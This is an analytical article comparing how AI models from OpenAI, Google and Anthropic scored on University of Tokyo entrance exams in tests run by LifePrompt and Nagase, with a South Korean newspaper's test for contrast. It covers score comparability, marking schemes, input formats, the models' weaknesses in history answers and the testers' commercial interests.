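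| Science total, University of Tokyo | o1, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Test (110) | about 100 | about 107 | +7 |
| Mathematics (120) | 38 | 120 | +82 |
| Japanese, English and two sciences (320) | about 236 | about 277 | +41 |
| Total (550) | 374 | 503.59 | +130 |

Mathematics provided nearly two thirds of the gain. If ChatGPT had scored 38 in mathematics again in 2026, with its other 2026 marks unchanged, its total would have been about 422. That would still have been a comfortable pass by the standard of earlier years, but too low for first place in science, as it was 31 points below the best applicant's score.

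Kawaijuku's instructors blamed the low 2025 score on faulty and incomplete written explanations. Nagase, a competitor that runs the Toshin prep schools, found in its own test in February that models' written explanations had improved. It reported that models no longer just get the right answer but also write out their reasoning accurately.

If LifePrompt's instructions asked for complete proofs in 2026 but not in 2025, that could still explain some of the gain, because the markers see only the model's final answer, which is much shorter than its hidden reasoning. It can't explain most of the gain, though, since Asia Business Daily reports that the 2025 model got fewer than half of the questions right.

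### Whether the yearly scores are comparable

LifePrompt ran both the 2025 and 2026 tests on a 550-point scale. Kawaijuku supplied the markers in both years, and some of them worked on both tests. Press accounts of the 2024 test give the model and the outcome but don't identify the markers.

The input format probably changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests. In 2026 LifePrompt gave ChatGPT images of the questions. DeepSeek R1 can read only text, so in 2025 somebody must have typed or extracted the questions for at least that model, and described the figures or left them out. It isn't clear from the accounts whether o1 got the same text. If it did, the 2026 model did better with a format that is normally harder, and the scores understate the improvement.

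The exams also change every year, but too little to explain ChatGPT's gains. Between 2024 and 2025, the average total of admitted applicants changed by about 9 points or less in all six Tokyo categories. ChatGPT's science total rose by at least 60 points over the same period, since GPT-4 can't have scored more than 314 in 2024. It rose by another 130 points from 2025 to 2026, even though Nagase considered the 2026 mathematics paper harder for science applicants.

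So the rise is real, and most of it must come from the models. But the scores can't give a precise rate of improvement, because LifePrompt tested whatever OpenAI model was current, and the three models differ in size, training and how much they reason before answering. A trend line through the three scores would be little help in predicting how the next model will do.

### Toshin's test on the exam days

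Nagase ran its test on 25 and 26 February 2026, as soon as each day's exam ended, and published the results on 3 March. That was almost eight weeks before LifePrompt's announcement and about a week before Tokyo announced who had passed. The top passing scores did not exist yet, so Nagase compared the models with the usual pass mark, which it put at around 60 percent of the combined total.

It used the newest versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. It left out DeepSeek because DeepSeek's models had done poorly in a preliminary trial in 2025, and because Nagase considered the latest version, from December 2025, old. GPT-5.2 also came out that month, so the poor trial was presumably the main reason.

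Staff typed out the questions, loaded the figures as images, and told the models how long each written answer should be, counting 30 characters to a line where the paper set no character limit. They gave the models no preparatory material, so that the test would measure their unaided ability. Toshin's teaching department wrote reference answers, a points allocation and marking criteria on the day of the exam. The markers used these to score the models' answers and gave partial credit.

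Nagase ran the test immediately so that solutions posted online couldn't affect it. This is a stronger safeguard than any the press reported for LifePrompt's February papers, although prep schools sometimes post their first solutions the same day.

Like Kawaijuku's instructors, Toshin's teachers had to estimate how the University of Tokyo marks, but they had only hours to do it. Although they do this every year for their own students, a marking scheme written in a day will probably miss some acceptable answers, especially in history.

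All three models scored at least 80 percent in both the humanities and the sciences. Claude came first in each, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2, and the highest score was close to 90 percent. An applicant who scored 80 percent on the second stage, or 352 of 440 points, would have needed only 17 of the 110 Common Test points to reach the 2025 minimum for Natural Sciences III.

The models were fastest in history, taking one to two minutes for the Japanese or world history paper, where an applicant has about 75. Mathematics took them longer, but still under 20 minutes. Nagase didn't test whether more reasoning would have improved the thin arguments that markers complained about, and the history papers may have taken less time because essays contain far less calculation than proofs.

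Claude couldn't finish one question because it required a drawing. The models also struggled to read information from diagrams, even though Nagase had supplied these as separate images.

In Japanese history, the University of Tokyo typically gives applicants a few historical sources and asks them to explain something about the period. A good answer uses the sources as evidence and restates them in the historians' terms that examiners expect. The models tended to summarise the sources instead. If a source listed villagers' complaints about several new taxes, for example, a summary would repeat the list, while a good answer would explain how the government was extending its control over the countryside.

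### Comparing the two 2026 tests

| | LifePrompt | Nagase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 |
| Google model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Exams | Common Test, and second-stage exams of Tokyo and Kyoto | Tokyo's second-stage exam |
| When the models took Tokyo's exam | Date not reported | On the exam days |
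| Questions | Images | Typed text, with figures as images |
| Marking | Kawaijuku instructors | Toshin's own scheme |
| Order in science | GPT-5.2, then Gemini; no total reported for Claude | Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 |
| Order in humanities | Gemini ahead of GPT-5.2; no total reported for Claude | Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2 |
| Reported weaknesses | Logical connections in history, overlong answers | Figures, use of historical sources |

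Most importantly, every model in both tests scored far above the pass mark, even though the markers and the ways of presenting the questions differed. Nagase's result also makes leaked solutions an unlikely explanation for LifePrompt's, because GPT-5.2 scored at least 80 percent within hours of the exam, without two months of posted answers.

GPT-5.2 was the only model in both tests. Judging from LifePrompt's totals, it earned about 90 percent of the second-stage points in science and 78 percent in the humanities. In Nagase's test it scored at least 80 percent in both and finished behind Claude, whose best score was just under 90. Its science score was therefore about the same as in LifePrompt's test or slightly lower, and its humanities score was slightly higher. If one group of markers had been consistently more generous, its scores would probably have been higher in both.

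Nagase gave its models a character count for every written answer, which may have helped in the humanities. Typed text may also have helped, since Japanese and history have the densest pages.

In history, Kawaijuku's instructors complained that the model connected facts poorly, and Toshin's markers complained that it summarised sources. In both cases, the model had the necessary material but didn't turn it into an explanation.

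ChatGPT's 25 percent in world history is harder to reconcile with Nagase's results. GPT-5.2 got all 80 points in humanities mathematics, so it needed at least 272 of the 360 points on the other humanities papers to reach 352. If world history was one of those papers and it earned only 15 points there, it must have averaged 86 percent in Japanese, English and its other history or geography paper. Toshin's complaints about Japanese history make that doubtful. Either Nagase counted a different pair of history and geography papers, or GPT-5.2 did much better in world history than it had for LifePrompt. The low score may therefore be partly the result of one bad attempt or one strict marking scheme.

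The two rankings differ less than they seem to. Gemini beat GPT-5.2 in the humanities in both tests. In science, GPT-5.2 finished only 7 points ahead of Gemini in LifePrompt's test, and Nagase used a newer Gemini. The main surprise is Claude's first place in Nagase's test. The obvious explanation is that Nagase used a newer version of Claude, but the input and marking also changed, and nobody ran the old and new versions under the same conditions. Neither ranking is much help to a buyer choosing between the three companies.

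### What the testers sell

LifePrompt builds AI agents for companies. Endo's slides describe agents that join a client's Slack channels, email and Zoom meetings and work much as a colleague would. The company also reorganises clients' documents so that AI can use them, and controls which staff can see what. Headlines about AI beating the best applicants to Japan's best-known universities are good advertising for the company.

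Nagase's interest is just as direct. It has a department that develops AI teaching material, and its press release follows the exam results with a description of its AI practice courses, which Nagase credits with raising admission rates. It also sells schools a system that helps teachers correct English compositions and short essays, and more than 10,000 students and teachers used the system in the 2025 school year. The release also advertises that Toshin's students scored 102.5 points out of 1,000 higher than other students on the 2026 Common Test. That comparison is weak evidence of the courses' effect, since families who pay for a prep school may differ from others in many ways.

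Both companies gain from high scores, so their agreement on the level is weaker evidence than agreement between two testers with nothing to gain. There is still some reason to trust them, because LifePrompt announced a failure in 2024 and Nagase told its customers about the trouble with figures and sources. Nagase also says it doesn't tie itself to any one AI, so it had no evident reason to prefer Claude. LifePrompt had less influence over its scores than Nagase did, because another company marked LifePrompt's test while Nagase marked its own.

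### A newspaper's test in South Korea

In November 2026, Jung, a reporter at the Korea Times, ran a test with a very different design on South Korea's college entrance exam. Each of the 74 answers was either right or wrong, so there was no marking scheme to dispute.

Jung also published several details missing from the accounts of LifePrompt's test, including the prompt given to Claude Opus 5.5 and its effort setting, "High". According to Claude's own account, the formulas in the exam files came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images itself. It also wrote short programs to check two probability questions with many possible combinations, and it estimated that the whole set took under five minutes. A log of the session would be better evidence, but the account suggests that code tools made little difference to Claude's perfect score, since it used them on only two questions.

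The results for free ChatGPT show the main drawback of marking only final answers. Of the 14 mathematics questions it missed, it answered only two wrongly and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. It got 94 percent of the questions it answered right. A Japanese marker would have read any working it had produced for those 12 and might have given partial credit, but they earned no credit under the Korean answer key.

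Any reader with the exam files and a subscription could repeat Jung's test in an afternoon. Repeating LifePrompt's or Nagase's would require experienced teachers and a marking scheme, because much of the Tokyo exam consists of written arguments. The Korean test didn't need teachers to grade it because it had no essays, the kind of question on which the models did worst in Japan. A model that knew the facts but couldn't connect them would therefore have lost no points for that weakness.
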